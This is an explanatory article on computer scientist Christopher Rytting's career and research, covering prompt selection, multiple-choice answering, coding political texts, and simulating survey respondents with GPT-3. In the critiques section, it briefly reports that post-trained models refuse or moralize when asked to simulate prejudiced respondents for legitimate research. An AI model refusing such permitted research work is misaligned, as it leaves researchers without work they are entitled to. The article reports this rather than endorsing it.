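# Christopher Rytting: from language-model methods to simulating human populations

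## Education, collaborators and later positions

Christopher Michael Rytting is a computer scientist who studies language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He did his graduate work at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah, in computer scientist David Wingate's laboratory. He is best known for two papers. *Out of One, Many* (2023), which he wrote with Wingate and four other BYU scholars, was an early test of whether a language model can stand in for opinion survey respondents. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which he wrote with eleven others, sets out ways to design AI systems for people whose values differ.

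The survey paper drew attention outside universities before it was published. The New York Times podcast Hard Fork discussed it, and Jack Clark, who writes the AI newsletter Import AI, ranked it among the most significant things the newsletter had ever covered. Rytting lists both in the curriculum vitae (CV) he wrote before April 2023. That CV is also the main source for his career up to then, so details such as his share in a grant application rest on his own word.

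### Economics first

Rytting earned two bachelor's degrees from BYU in April 2017, one in economics and one in applied and computational mathematics. In 2014 he had been an officer of the campus chapter of the political science honor society, where he helped arrange lectures and panels.

Rytting's first research was in economic modelling. From 2015 to 2018 he worked for a macroeconomics laboratory at BYU and for the Open Source Policy Center, a project of the American Enterprise Institute (a think tank in Washington, D.C.). He fitted curves to large tax datasets and helped program a dynamic general equilibrium model, which represents an economy as households and firms whose decisions must be consistent with one another over time. Economists use such models for dynamic scoring, which estimates how a tax change would affect the budget after people change their behavior in response. The project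 led to an article in *Public Finance Review*, though he leaves it off his own list of peer-reviewed publications.

He spent the summer of 2016 at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which maintains a statistical model of the American economy and has to estimate the model's parameters from data. In Bayesian statistics the result of such an estimate is a whole distribution over possible parameter values θ given the data y:

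p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) · p(θ)

Here p(θ) represents what the economists believed before they saw the data, and p(y | θ) is the probability of the data if θ were true. Economists usually can't write down the resulting distribution exactly, so they use a program to draw samples from it. The bank's existing program used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that can get stuck near one peak of the distribution when there are several. Rytting wrote a replacement that used sequential Monte Carlo, which moves many candidate values toward the distribution in stages and can cover separate peaks at once. He reports that it ran about ten times faster.

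In May 2018 he joined Wingate's laboratory as a research assistant, and that July he spent two weeks teaching optimization to about 30 students at the University of Chicago. The following year he founded BYU's Artificial Intelligence Club and was its president until May 2021. He recruited members from philosophy and neuroscience as well as from computer science and mathematics. He received his master's degree in computer science in December 2020. His thesis, *Leveraging the Inductive Bias of Large Language Models for Abstract Textual Reasoning* (2020), was about whether language models can learn to reason about simple situations described in words. The defense also served as his qualifying examination for the doctorate.

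### How a language model works

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to assign a probability to each possible next word. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "banana" a tiny one. To produce text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the step, so it can continue any text at all. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole passage of n words is the product of the steps:

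P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the words that actually came next in the training text. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this encourages a model to learn how speech is distributed across the people who wrote the text. If 60% of writers would finish a sentence one way and 40% another, a well-trained model should give the two endings roughly those probabilities.

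Much of Rytting's research starts from the idea that a model that reproduces the spread of what people write might also reproduce the spread of what they think. It might not, since the people who write most of the text on the internet are not a representative sample of any country. In *GPTs for Those Who Know and Love OLS*, an introduction for people trained in conventional statistics, Bilinski, Goldwasser and Ali (2026) observe that most researchers never see a model's probabilities because they use it through a chat window and not as a statistical model.

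A prompt is the text that someone gives a model to continue or answer. The probability of each word depends on the words before it, so a different prompt produces different answers even though the model's parameters stay the same. Conditioning means deliberately changing the prompt to change these probabilities. For example, a researcher might put "I am a retired farmer and I usually vote Republican" before a question about taxes, which replaces P(answer | question) with P(answer | description, question).

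Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task, such as several thousand film reviews, each labeled favorable or hostile. This changes the model's parameters and makes it better at that task, but someone has to supply the examples.

Post-training follows the first stage of training and turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and human preferences. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Sorensen and colleagues object that this method trains models toward an average preference and treats the differences between people as noise. This is a serious problem for researchers who want a model to imitate a varied population, because they are trying to measure those differences.

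### Doctoral work and two grants

By 2021 Rytting was presenting this research to political scientists. Between July 2021 and June 2022 he gave five conference talks with BYU colleagues from that field. In October 2021 he entered the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a contest to find ways to reduce political violence, polarization and anti-democratic attitudes among Americans. He used language models to simulate people's reactions to possible interventions and submitted several that looked promising.

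In the summer of 2022, Rytting was a research intern at the chipmaker NVIDIA. He used models with about 100 billion parameters to generate artificial training examples, then fine-tuned models on them. He returned to BYU that autumn and taught an introductory programming course to about 70 students.

By his own account, Rytting also "helped significantly to shape and write" two successful grant applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. He was not a principal investigator, the person formally responsible for a grant, on either.

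The earlier grant, *Harnessing Accurate Bias in Large-Scale Language Models*, ran from 2021 to 2023 under an NSF scheme for exploratory research. The project started from the idea that a model's biases, which computer scientists usually treat as defects to remove, may accurately mirror those of particular groups among the people who wrote its training text. If so, researchers could use the model to study those groups. Rytting and the political scientist Joshua Gubler had given a talk under nearly the same title in July 2021.

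The second grant, for 2022 to 2025, was for the LanguageLens, a computing system for training and running very large models. Wingate argued in *NSF MRI: Acquisition of the LanguageLens for Large-Scale Language Modeling* that universities needed such a system because companies had stopped releasing the weights of their best models. Outsiders could not inspect the 175 billion parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3. The nonprofit EleutherAI published its models, but the largest had 6 billion parameters. BYU planned to train larger models with EleutherAI and release the weights, subject to ethical considerations.

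The core project for the machine concerned algorithmic fidelity, the group's term for how accurately a model reproduces the patterns linking ideas, attitudes and social circumstances within human groups. Wingate listed possible uses, including a cheap substitute for polling and a way for therapists to rehearse an appointment with a simulated patient. The application also contains the claim that a model with algorithmic fidelity will "by definition" respond to prompts with the same conditional probabilities as a human. This definition describes an ideal, and only a comparison with human data can show whether any actual model comes near it, and for which groups and questions.

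### The collaborators

Wingate supplied the laboratory and much of the technical background. According to BYU SAIL's *David Wingate* profile, Wingate earned a doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2008, spent four years at MIT, partly in a group that studied human cognition with computational methods, and then worked at Analog Devices for three years. Wingate's earlier specialty was probabilistic programming, in which a researcher writes a statistical model as a computer program and leaves the inference to software. Rytting had done similar work at the New York Fed. Wingate is a co-author of every paper from 2021 to 2023 on the *Christopher Michael Rytting* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography.

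Nancy Fulda, the other computer scientist among the faculty collaborators, wrote a 2019 BYU thesis on representing the meaning of sentences as numbers that software can process. Fulda now runs the university's DRAGN Lab, which studies both language-model methods and the models' effects on society, according to BYU. Fulda worked with Rytting on the survey paper and two others, one on choosing prompts and one on using models to label documents.

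The three political scientists contributed questions to put to a model and knowledge of the human data needed to check its answers. Lisa Argyle studies how people talk about politics and persuade one another in everyday life. She joined the BYU faculty in 2018 and in 2023 became an associate co-principal investigator of the Cooperative Election Study (CES), a large American survey, according to the CES page *Associate Co-PI Lisa Argyle*. Ethan Busby, a political psychologist, studies how democracies should respond to extremism and co-founded SAIL, a BYU research group, according to BYU SAIL's *Ethan Busby* profile. Gubler, an associate professor when Rytting wrote his CV, has led research on reducing prejudice and was one of Rytting's three named references.

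*Out of One, Many* lists its six authors alphabetically, and Rytting's CV puts an asterisk beside every name, which usually means that co-authors claim equal contributions. It is therefore hard to tell how they divided the work, and Rytting's place as fifth author does not indicate his share. The joint talks show that he presented the research to political scientists as well as computer scientists. He gave three of the five with Argyle, one with Busby and one with Gubler.

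Taylor Sorensen was one of the group's student members. Sorensen, Joshua Robinson and Rytting have the same asterisk on a 2022 paper about choosing prompts, *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*. (The CV mistakenly lists it under the title of a different paper; the title given here is from dblp.) Sorensen went on to doctoral research at the University of Washington, became first author of the pluralism paper there, and joined the company humans& in November 2025. In a January 2026 post, *On joining humans&*, Sorensen described the move as a chance to continue themes from the PhD, above all the conviction that developers should build AI systems to support differences between people. Niloofar Mireshghallah, another co-author of the pluralism paper, also works at humans&.

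### After BYU

Rytting's CV gives April 2023 as the expected date of his doctorate, but public documents do not establish when, or whether, BYU awarded it. BYU ScholarsArchive, the university's online repository, lists his 2020 thesis under computer science but no doctoral dissertation under his name through 2024. This is weak evidence, because such lists can be incomplete. On his personal homepage, Rytting refers to his PhD in the past tense and says he is looking for his next research agenda, meaning a job. The page is undated, so he could have written it before or after his time at the University of Washington.

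Two preprints from February 2024 list Rytting under the University of Washington's computer science department. One is by Sorensen and colleagues. The other is *IMBUE* (Lin, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a study of a program that lets people practice difficult conversations with a simulated partner. Tim Althoff, also at Washington, co-authored both. Neither paper gives Rytting's job title, and the affiliation would fit a postdoctoral researcher, a staff member or a visitor equally well.

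The newest item in dblp's record, which runs to February 2026, is a January 2026 preprint. It introduces Terminal-Bench, a set of hard, realistic tasks for testing AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Rytting is listed near the end of several dozen authors. The second author, Alexander Glenn Shaw, had worked with him at BYU on the paper about choosing prompts. The public record of Rytting's career ends with this preprint and includes no confirmed title at Washington and no confirmed employer since.

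## Reasoning in text, choosing prompts and labelling documents

Between 2020 and 2023, Rytting worked on four papers about getting reliable answers from language models. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in these papers and would score much higher on most of the tests. The methods have remained more relevant than the scores, and some of the problems persist, such as answers that change when the options are reordered.

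### Moving objects and finding routes

Rytting turned his master's thesis into a paper with Wingate for the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. They wanted to know whether general training on text gives a model a useful inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that determine how a learner generalizes from a few examples. Text about the world reflects how the world works, so a model trained on a lot of it might need little further training to learn the rules of a small imaginary world.

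They fine-tuned T5, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, on short scenarios that a program generated from templates. In the container task, a bin might hold a ball and a snake while a box holds a quilt. Someone moves the quilt to the bin, and the model must list what each container now holds. In the navigation task, the text describes which rooms are north, south, east or west of one another. The model either gives a route between two rooms or names the room where a given route ends.

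The training scenarios for the container task had two to eight objects in two or three containers. Rytting and Wingate varied the nouns and the size of the problem separately. The model's answer was exactly right 78% of the time with nouns that were not in the fine-tuning data, compared with 79% for familiar nouns. It also got most answers exactly right well beyond the training range, in tests with up to 19 objects and five containers.

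The model scored 86% with verbs, better than with new nouns, although the researchers had expected verbs to do worse because a bin can't contain "a dethrone". With random strings of letters and digits it was exactly right only 44% of the time, but 96% of its individual statements were correct. This suggests it had partly learned to copy whatever stood in the noun's place, which takes less knowledge of the world than the idea of a helpful inductive bias implies.

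Another experiment supports the idea better. Rytting and Wingate replaced every English word in the templates with an invented one ("contains" became "sixnqkxb") and left the nouns alone. The two versions had identical structure, so a learner that knew no English should have found them equally easy. T5 learned the gibberish version more slowly. (Invented words also break into more tokens, which might explain part of the gap.)

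In the navigation task, the model found 82% of routes on the kind of map it had trained on, with three to eight rooms and routes of up to five steps. It could handle maps with more rooms but failed completely on longer routes, sometimes giving the right directions without the last step. It could handle some longer routes when it only had to name the final room, so Rytting and Wingate suspected that the model had trouble writing answers longer than any in its training data.

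Finally, they combined the tasks. Someone takes a book from a bin in one room, walks through several others and puts it down, and the model has to list what every container now holds. Models that first trained for 1,000 steps on navigation and 1,000 on containers learned this faster than models that trained only on the combined task, and ended up better at it. The benefit was the same when the order of the simpler tasks was reversed or the two were mixed together. Rytting and Wingate argue that the models kept the simpler skills and only had to learn to combine them. But these models also had 2,000 extra steps of practice on similar sentences. No comparison group spent those steps on something unrelated, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the skills themselves.

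### Choosing a prompt without an answer key

Most users of GPT-3 could change only the prompt, not the model's parameters, and two prompts that mean the same thing to a person could produce very different accuracy. Researchers can compare prompts by testing them on labeled examples, but for a new task they may not have any. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022), Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues proposed choosing the prompt with the highest mutual information between the input texts and the model's answers.

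Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

X is the input text and Y is the model's answer. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a set of answers with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p · log₂ p, which is zero when one answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely. To estimate H(Y), the researcher averages the model's answer probabilities over all the texts and takes the entropy of that average. To estimate H(Y | X), they calculate the entropy for each text and average the results.

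Suppose there are two film reviews and two prompts. Prompt A is "Is this review favorable?" and prompt B is "Did the reviewer have a nice evening?"

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" for review 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of "yes" for review 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average probability of "yes" | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| H(Y), in bits | 1.000 | 0.722 |
| H(Y \| X), in bits | 0.469 | 0.675 |
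| Mutual information, in bits | 0.531 | 0.047 |

Prompt B leads to "yes" almost regardless of the review, so its answers carry little information about the text. The method therefore picks prompt A, without anyone having to know which review was favorable. But because the method doesn't check whether answers are correct, a prompt that reversed all of prompt A's answers would score the same mutual information and be wrong every time. Sorensen and colleagues warn that high mutual information doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the method can't find a good prompt if all the candidates are bad.

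They wrote 20 templates for each of eight standard datasets and tested the templates on eight models. On the largest version of GPT-3, the chosen template beat the average one on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, its score was 90% of the way from the average template's score to the best template's.

The method was less dependable on smaller models. It also couldn't help much when every template was poor. On a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the best template reached only 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Even two unlabeled examples were enough to choose a much better template than average. With more examples, choosing by accuracy often worked better, but that requires labels.

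### Letters or answer texts

Exams and opinion surveys often offer a fixed list of answers, and there are two ways to put such a question to a language model. The usual way in 2022 was to give the model the question alone, compute the probability of each answer's text as a continuation and pick the highest. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, objected that this confuses how likely an answer is to be right with how likely its wording is. A correct answer in odd wording can score lower than a wrong one in everyday wording. Longer answers also tend to score lower, because every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. Researchers had corrections for this, but different corrections could select different answers.

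Robinson and colleagues instead listed the options in the prompt as A, B, C and so on, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters. The model could then use all the options together when answering, and it had to process the prompt only once rather than once per option.

This works only if the model links each letter to its answer, an ability they called multiple-choice symbol binding. GPT-3 often failed to do this. For example, when asked which plant grows well in a greenhouse, it gave A the highest probability when A was pizza and C was French beans, and still did so when the two were swapped.

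To measure this ability, they put the options in every possible order and found the answer the model chose most often. The model's score is the share of orders in which it chose that answer. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. A model that chose French beans in 18 of them would score 75%. One that always chose A would score 25%, because each answer is option A in six of the 24. The score measures consistency, so a model that chose pizza in every order would score 100%.

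On 100 science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. GPT-3 scored higher, but only about half as high as Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on computer code, and InstructGPT, which it made by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions. The models' accuracy differed in the same way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best way of scoring answer texts and, after the slash, for letters.

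| Model | Science questions | Story endings | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4 / 41.4 | 76.4 / 70.8 | 57.2 / 50.2 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4 / 77.4 | 82.4 / 97.6 | 66.8 / 89.6 |
| Codex | 65.6 / 83.0 | 84.0 / 97.4 | 67.0 / 89.2 |

Using letters lowered GPT-3's accuracy but greatly improved that of the other two models. Across 20 datasets, letters raised Codex's accuracy by an average of 9.7 percentage points when the prompt included several solved examples, and Codex set new records on nine of them. A direct test also supported the paper's explanation. Randomly changing the capitalization of the answers lowered accuracy by an average of 12.4 points with text scoring and 1.3 points with letters. Robinson and colleagues published the paper in 2023 at ICLR, another major machine learning conference.

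Later models are less affected by answer order, but the effect remains. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer in each of four positions on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V4's gap fell from 8.1 points to 1.5 when the prompt told it to think step by step, and the effect almost disappeared in models that reason at length before answering. The gap could still be large outside English, as it was for GPT-5.2 in Chinese, at 20.8 points. Small gaps on an exam also don't guarantee small gaps on a survey, because exam questions have correct answers, which help a capable model choose the same option wherever it appears, and opinion questions don't.

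Order matters in other uses of models too. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models writing their own multiple-choice questions rarely make D the correct answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that answer position affected the accuracy of every reward model tested. Reward models score answers during post-training, so they could pass the bias on to the assistants that companies build with them.

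### Coding political texts

Political scientists often need to sort thousands of speeches, headlines or survey comments into categories, a task they call coding and usually hire students to do. In *Towards Coding Social Science Datasets with Language Models*, Rytting, Sorensen and colleagues (2023) tried using GPT-3 instead. They gave it an instruction, a list of categories where needed, two or three labeled examples and the text to code, then took the most probable next token as its answer. The prompt paper had used the same method, which works only if each category starts with a different token.

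Rytting and Argyle presented the coding project in October 2021, before its publication, as "Coding for the Social Sciences with GPT-3", the title that his CV wrongly gives to the prompt paper. By then Rytting had given three talks on simulating people with language models, the first that July. The simulation work therefore developed alongside the coding project rather than out of it. The two projects also shared data, since some of the texts that GPT-3 coded were descriptions of Republicans and Democrats that it had written for the simulation study.

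There were 7,675 of these descriptions, most only a few words long. Online workers with little training rated them on five points, such as whether they were positive and whether they mentioned a social group. Rytting and colleagues checked whether adding GPT-3 as an extra coder raised the overall agreement. Agreement rose a lot on two points and slightly on two others, but it fell on whether a description mentioned character traits, where the workers' ratings barely correlated with one another (0.07 to 0.08).

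Two harder datasets came from the Comparative Agendas Project, which sorts political documents and news by policy area. On 326 summaries of congressional hearings, with 21 categories, GPT-3 matched the project's original label 60% of the time. Three trained human coders scored 63%, 66% and 55%. On 560 *New York Times* headlines, with 28 categories, GPT-3 scored 55% and four human coders scored between 45% and 59%. The original coders of the headlines had also read the first three paragraphs of each article, so some disagreement with their labels was inevitable. GPT-3 tended to do well on the categories where people did well.

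The fourth dataset had the most demanding human standard. Two intensively trained coders had marked whether short statements by readers of *The Guardian* were populist, meaning they set a virtuous people against a malicious elite. The two coders' agreement was 0.81 out of a perfect 1, and adding GPT-3 lowered it to 0.77. A conventional classifier trained on 3,000 labeled statements matched the human codes 86% of the time, while GPT-3 matched them 79% of the time with only four labeled statements.

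The difference between four examples and 3,000 is the main evidence for the claim that GPT-3 was cheaper. Rytting and colleagues give no prices, and their preprint still has a placeholder where the figure for the populism results should be. They also adjusted GPT-3's probabilities on the policy datasets using a set of texts with equal numbers from each category. This added 4 to 5 points of accuracy but requires labelling those texts first. Wording mattered less here than in the prompt paper, and accuracy on the headlines stayed between 50% and 57% when the format changed.

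Newer models have strengthened the case for coding by machine. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models repeat coding tasks from 14 political science studies, and did the same tasks themselves. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed more, they averaged 0.61 with one another, and all but the oldest model averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. Models and people also disagreed over the same texts. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions, agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. None of the three had trained on the tasks, so the study compares models with careful readers and doesn't show that models match a trained team.

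They suggest reporting a range for texts that remain ambiguous. If 30 of 100 speeches are clearly populist and ten are ambiguous, the share is between 30% and 40%.

However, agreement with people doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. If a model codes 95% of speeches correctly but most of its mistakes are rural politicians wrongly marked as populist, a researcher could find a difference between rural and urban politicians that doesn't exist. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) puts the risk of a wrong statistical conclusion at 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for classifying ideology, depending on the model and its settings. Tasks on which human experts agreed were no safer. By picking a convenient model and prompt, a researcher could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. The risk was about 20% with 1,000 human labels and no model, and 31% to 50% when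 human and model labels were mixed without a statistical correction.

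## Simulating survey respondents with GPT-3

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) argued that GPT-3 had many biases and that the prompt determined which of them appeared. This differs from the usual view of a language model's bias as a single slant, for example toward one party or against one ethnic group. When the prompt described a white man who was a strong Republican, GPT-3's four words for Democrats were "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". When it described a Hispanic man who was a strong Democrat, the words for Republicans were "ignorant", "racist", "misogynist" and "homophobic". A researcher who averaged over such answers would miss both patterns. The group wanted to know whether the patterns matched those of real Republicans and Democrats closely enough to be useful.

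They proposed four criteria for this match, or algorithmic fidelity:

- People can't tell the model's answers from human ones. The group called this a social science Turing test, after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether it can pass for a person.
- People who read an answer can work out important facts about the person in the prompt (backward continuity).
- The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
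- The answers show the same relationships among ideas, demographics and behavior as human data (pattern correspondence).

They set no minimum scores and asked instead for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups. Much of the later dispute is about how closely simulated answers must match human ones.

### From a respondent to a probability

The group started from real surveys and used a program to turn each participant's recorded answers into a backstory, a short first-person description made of stock sentences. Some of the wording was crude. In one study, the program described anyone aged 25 to 39 as "middle-aged" and anyone over 60 as "very old". The model's answers to all the backstories form a silicon sample.

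Taking the backstories from a representative survey also corrects for the fact that some people write much more of the internet than others. If V is a vote and B a backstory, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

where the sum runs over all backstories. Suppose GPT-3 gives retired farmers a 70% chance of voting Republican and students a 25% chance. If students wrote 90% of the training text and farmers 10%, the overall figure would be 29.5%. In a population with equal numbers of each, it should be 47.5%. The survey supplies the right P(B), but it can't repair P(V | B). If the model is wrong about farmers, a perfect sample of farmers will reproduce the mistake.

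To get a vote, the researchers ended the backstory with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" and looked at the probabilities for the next token. Several tokens can mean the same candidate, so they added those together and ignored everything else. Take an invented churchgoing Republican woman of 52. Suppose the probabilities after her backstory are 0.30 for "Donald", 0.24 for "Trump", 0.10 for "Hillary" and 0.08 for "Clinton", with the remaining 0.28 spread over words like "the". Then

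P(Trump) = (0.30 + 0.24) / (0.30 + 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.75

To compare this with what the real woman reported, they counted any probability above 0.5 as a Republican vote. That is reasonable for one person, but it removes variety across a group. A hundred people with her backstory would all count as Trump voters, although the model's probability implies that about 75 would vote for him.

### Words for Republicans and Democrats

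The first study used a survey that Busby had helped write, in which Americans gave four words to describe each party's supporters. GPT-3 produced lists for 2,107 silicon counterparts of the participants. The group then recruited 2,873 people online to judge the human and GPT-3 lists without knowing which was which.

The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, so they couldn't tell the two apart, though they had only four words per list to go on. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, where random guessing would get 33%. GPT-3's lists therefore contained clues to party, but weaker ones. GPT-3's lists, which cost $29 to generate, also mentioned social groups about 8 percentage points more often than the human lists and personality traits about 6 points less often.

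### Votes in three elections

The second study used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, for the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The backstories covered race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and whether the person discussed politics. For 2012 and 2016, they also included state of residence and feelings about the American flag.

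GPT-3's average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, while 40.4% of ANES respondents reported voting for him. For Donald Trump, the model's average was 43.2% in 2016, compared with a reported 47.7%, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The model's errors favored the Democrat in 2012 and 2016 and the Republican in 2020. The table shows how often the model's predicted vote matched the respondent's.

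| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

For independents in 2020, GPT-3's predictions were about as accurate as a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time with two candidates. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69, 0.73 and 0.77 for the three full samples.

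The 2020 election was not a very hard test of whether the method works on new events. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it couldn't have contained the result, but Trump had already run in 2016 and most Americans vote for their own party. When the researchers removed parts of the 2016 backstory, party was more useful than ideology for predicting votes. Without either, the other eight facts together still predicted votes better than any one of them alone, which suggests the model was combining them. Adding some facts, such as the person's state, slightly lowered accuracy.

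### Relationships among answers

In the third and most demanding study, the prompt was an interview containing a 2016 ANES respondent's answers to eleven questions, and GPT-3 had to answer a twelfth. The group repeated this with each question in turn, which took more than 50,000 prompts. They measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (one answer determines the other).

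On average, GPT-3's value was only 0.026 below the human one, but this understates the errors because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The relationship between party and vote was 0.48 among humans and 0.37 with GPT-3's votes, which is fairly close. But the relationship between ideology and churchgoing fell from 0.28 to 0.07 when GPT-3's answers about churchgoing replaced the human ones. Discussing politics and going to church were almost unrelated among humans, at 0.01, but the value rose to 0.18 with GPT-3's answers.

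The answers themselves fit much worse than the relationships between them:

| | ANES respondents | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80.3% | 97.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Male | 48.1% | 75.9% |
| Average age | 50 | 35 |
| Graduate degree | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Voted for Trump (of voters) | 43.8% | 24.5% |
| Voted for Clinton | 48.4% | 23.3% |
| Voted for someone else | 7.8% | 52.3% |

Race, gender and age matter less here, since a researcher would normally put them in the backstory. But a researcher would want to ask about vote choice, and over half of GPT-3's voters chose neither main candidate. The second study counted only the two main candidates, so this problem didn't show up in its results. "Someone else" was also the last option in the list, and position alone can affect a model's answer. These figures cover only the 1,782 of 4,270 respondents for whom both the person and the model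 gave a valid answer to every question. When the researchers reduced the randomness in GPT-3's answers almost to zero, it identified every respondent as white.

### Early reception and first uses

Within a month of the September 2022 preprint, Clark (2022) wrote in *Import AI 305* that he expected some researchers to test survey designs on simulated people before polling real ones. He also warned that propagandists could rehearse influence campaigns the same way, a danger the BYU group had already raised. Argyle and colleagues published the final version in *Political Analysis* in February 2023.

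Others had the idea too. In a comment under Clark's newsletter, Adam Kalai of Microsoft Research pointed to *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), a preprint by Aher, Arriaga and himself that appeared the month before the BYU group's. They simulated different people by changing the name and title in the prompt, then reran four classic experiments. In three of them, larger models reproduced the human results better. The BYU group, however, had already given two conference talks called "Out of One, Many" in August and September 2021.

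Before the preprint appeared, Rytting had used simulated reactions to choose his entries for the Strengthening Democracy Challenge. This use requires less accuracy than polling, because a bad simulation wastes a contest entry rather than misinforming everyone who reads a poll. Rytting's CV doesn't say how the entries did, so they aren't evidence that the simulated reactions were accurate.

Companies now sell simulated polls. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's website, describes presentations by two of them, Aaru and Electric Twin, at a conference on polling in the 2024 American election.

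### Too little variation

Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that simulated answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt and the date of the test, according to Suchecki and Florès's *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). The date matters because companies update their models. A simulated sample could match average opinion on taxes and still misstate how much people disagree or how strongly income predicts their views.

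The BYU group, now without Rytting, looked for part of the explanation in post-training. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) compared versions of six open models with and without post-training. They expected a trade-off, because earlier research had found that post-training makes models better at adopting a persona but narrows their answers and makes their probabilities reflect the training text less accurately. It also teaches models to refuse some requests, which is a problem for researchers who need to simulate prejudiced respondents realistically. How often a model refuses can also depend on details such as the sports team a persona supports.

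They first checked whether each model would adopt a persona and answer without refusing or moralizing, then repeated and extended earlier work on silicon samples. Neither version was better for every purpose, and they advise researchers to test several models on the task at hand. This helps explain why different teams get different results, but the objection remains, because a researcher still needs human answers to know which model to trust.

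Results also depend on how researchers get an answer from the model. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2016 vote study and parts of two others with ten open models and eight ways of getting an answer. Reading the first token's probabilities, as the BYU group had done, sometimes worked as well as other methods on large models but did badly on small ones. Restricting the model's output to the listed options generally worked better and was less sensitive to format. When the researchers reversed the options or replaced them with letters, agreement among the largest models' answers was 0.74 with restricted output and 0.27 with first-token probabilities, where 1 is perfect. The models tested were all post-trained or reasoning models, so the results don't show that the method was wrong for the original GPT-3.

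Asking the model to write out a probability for every option was the best way to reproduce the spread of opinion. Miller (2025) reports in *Social Science Moves In Silico* that Nicole Meister and colleagues at Stanford also got more human-like variation this way. Their results improved further when the prompt included the group's real answers to a related question.

### Flattened groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) objected that language models misrepresent identity groups and flatten them by making their members seem more alike than they are. A silicon sample could include the right number of Black women and still give nearly all of them the same opinion.

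Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept that this happens and consider it fixable. They suggest that when a prompt mentions someone's race, the model may draw on text about that race as well as text by its members, and that post-training might then reward the most typical answer. They propose adding more detail, such as varied names or signs of social class that match the real population. They also argue that developers should remove only the biases that make a simulation less accurate. For example, a model should make 90% of Fortune 500 chief executives men, but it should not make most American pharmacists men, because 60% are women.

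Their best example is a study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for up to two hours each and put each person's whole transcript in the prompt. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as did the people's own answers from two weeks earlier. The interviews also reduced the differences in accuracy between demographic groups. More detail hasn't always helped this much. In 19 studies by Peng and colleagues (2026), which Suchecki and Florès summarize, simulations built from rich data on individuals had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those individuals' answers. The two figures measure different things. A model can match many answers by choosing common ones, but it gets a high correlation only if it predicts who differs from the average.

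### Plausible answers, doubtful questionnaires

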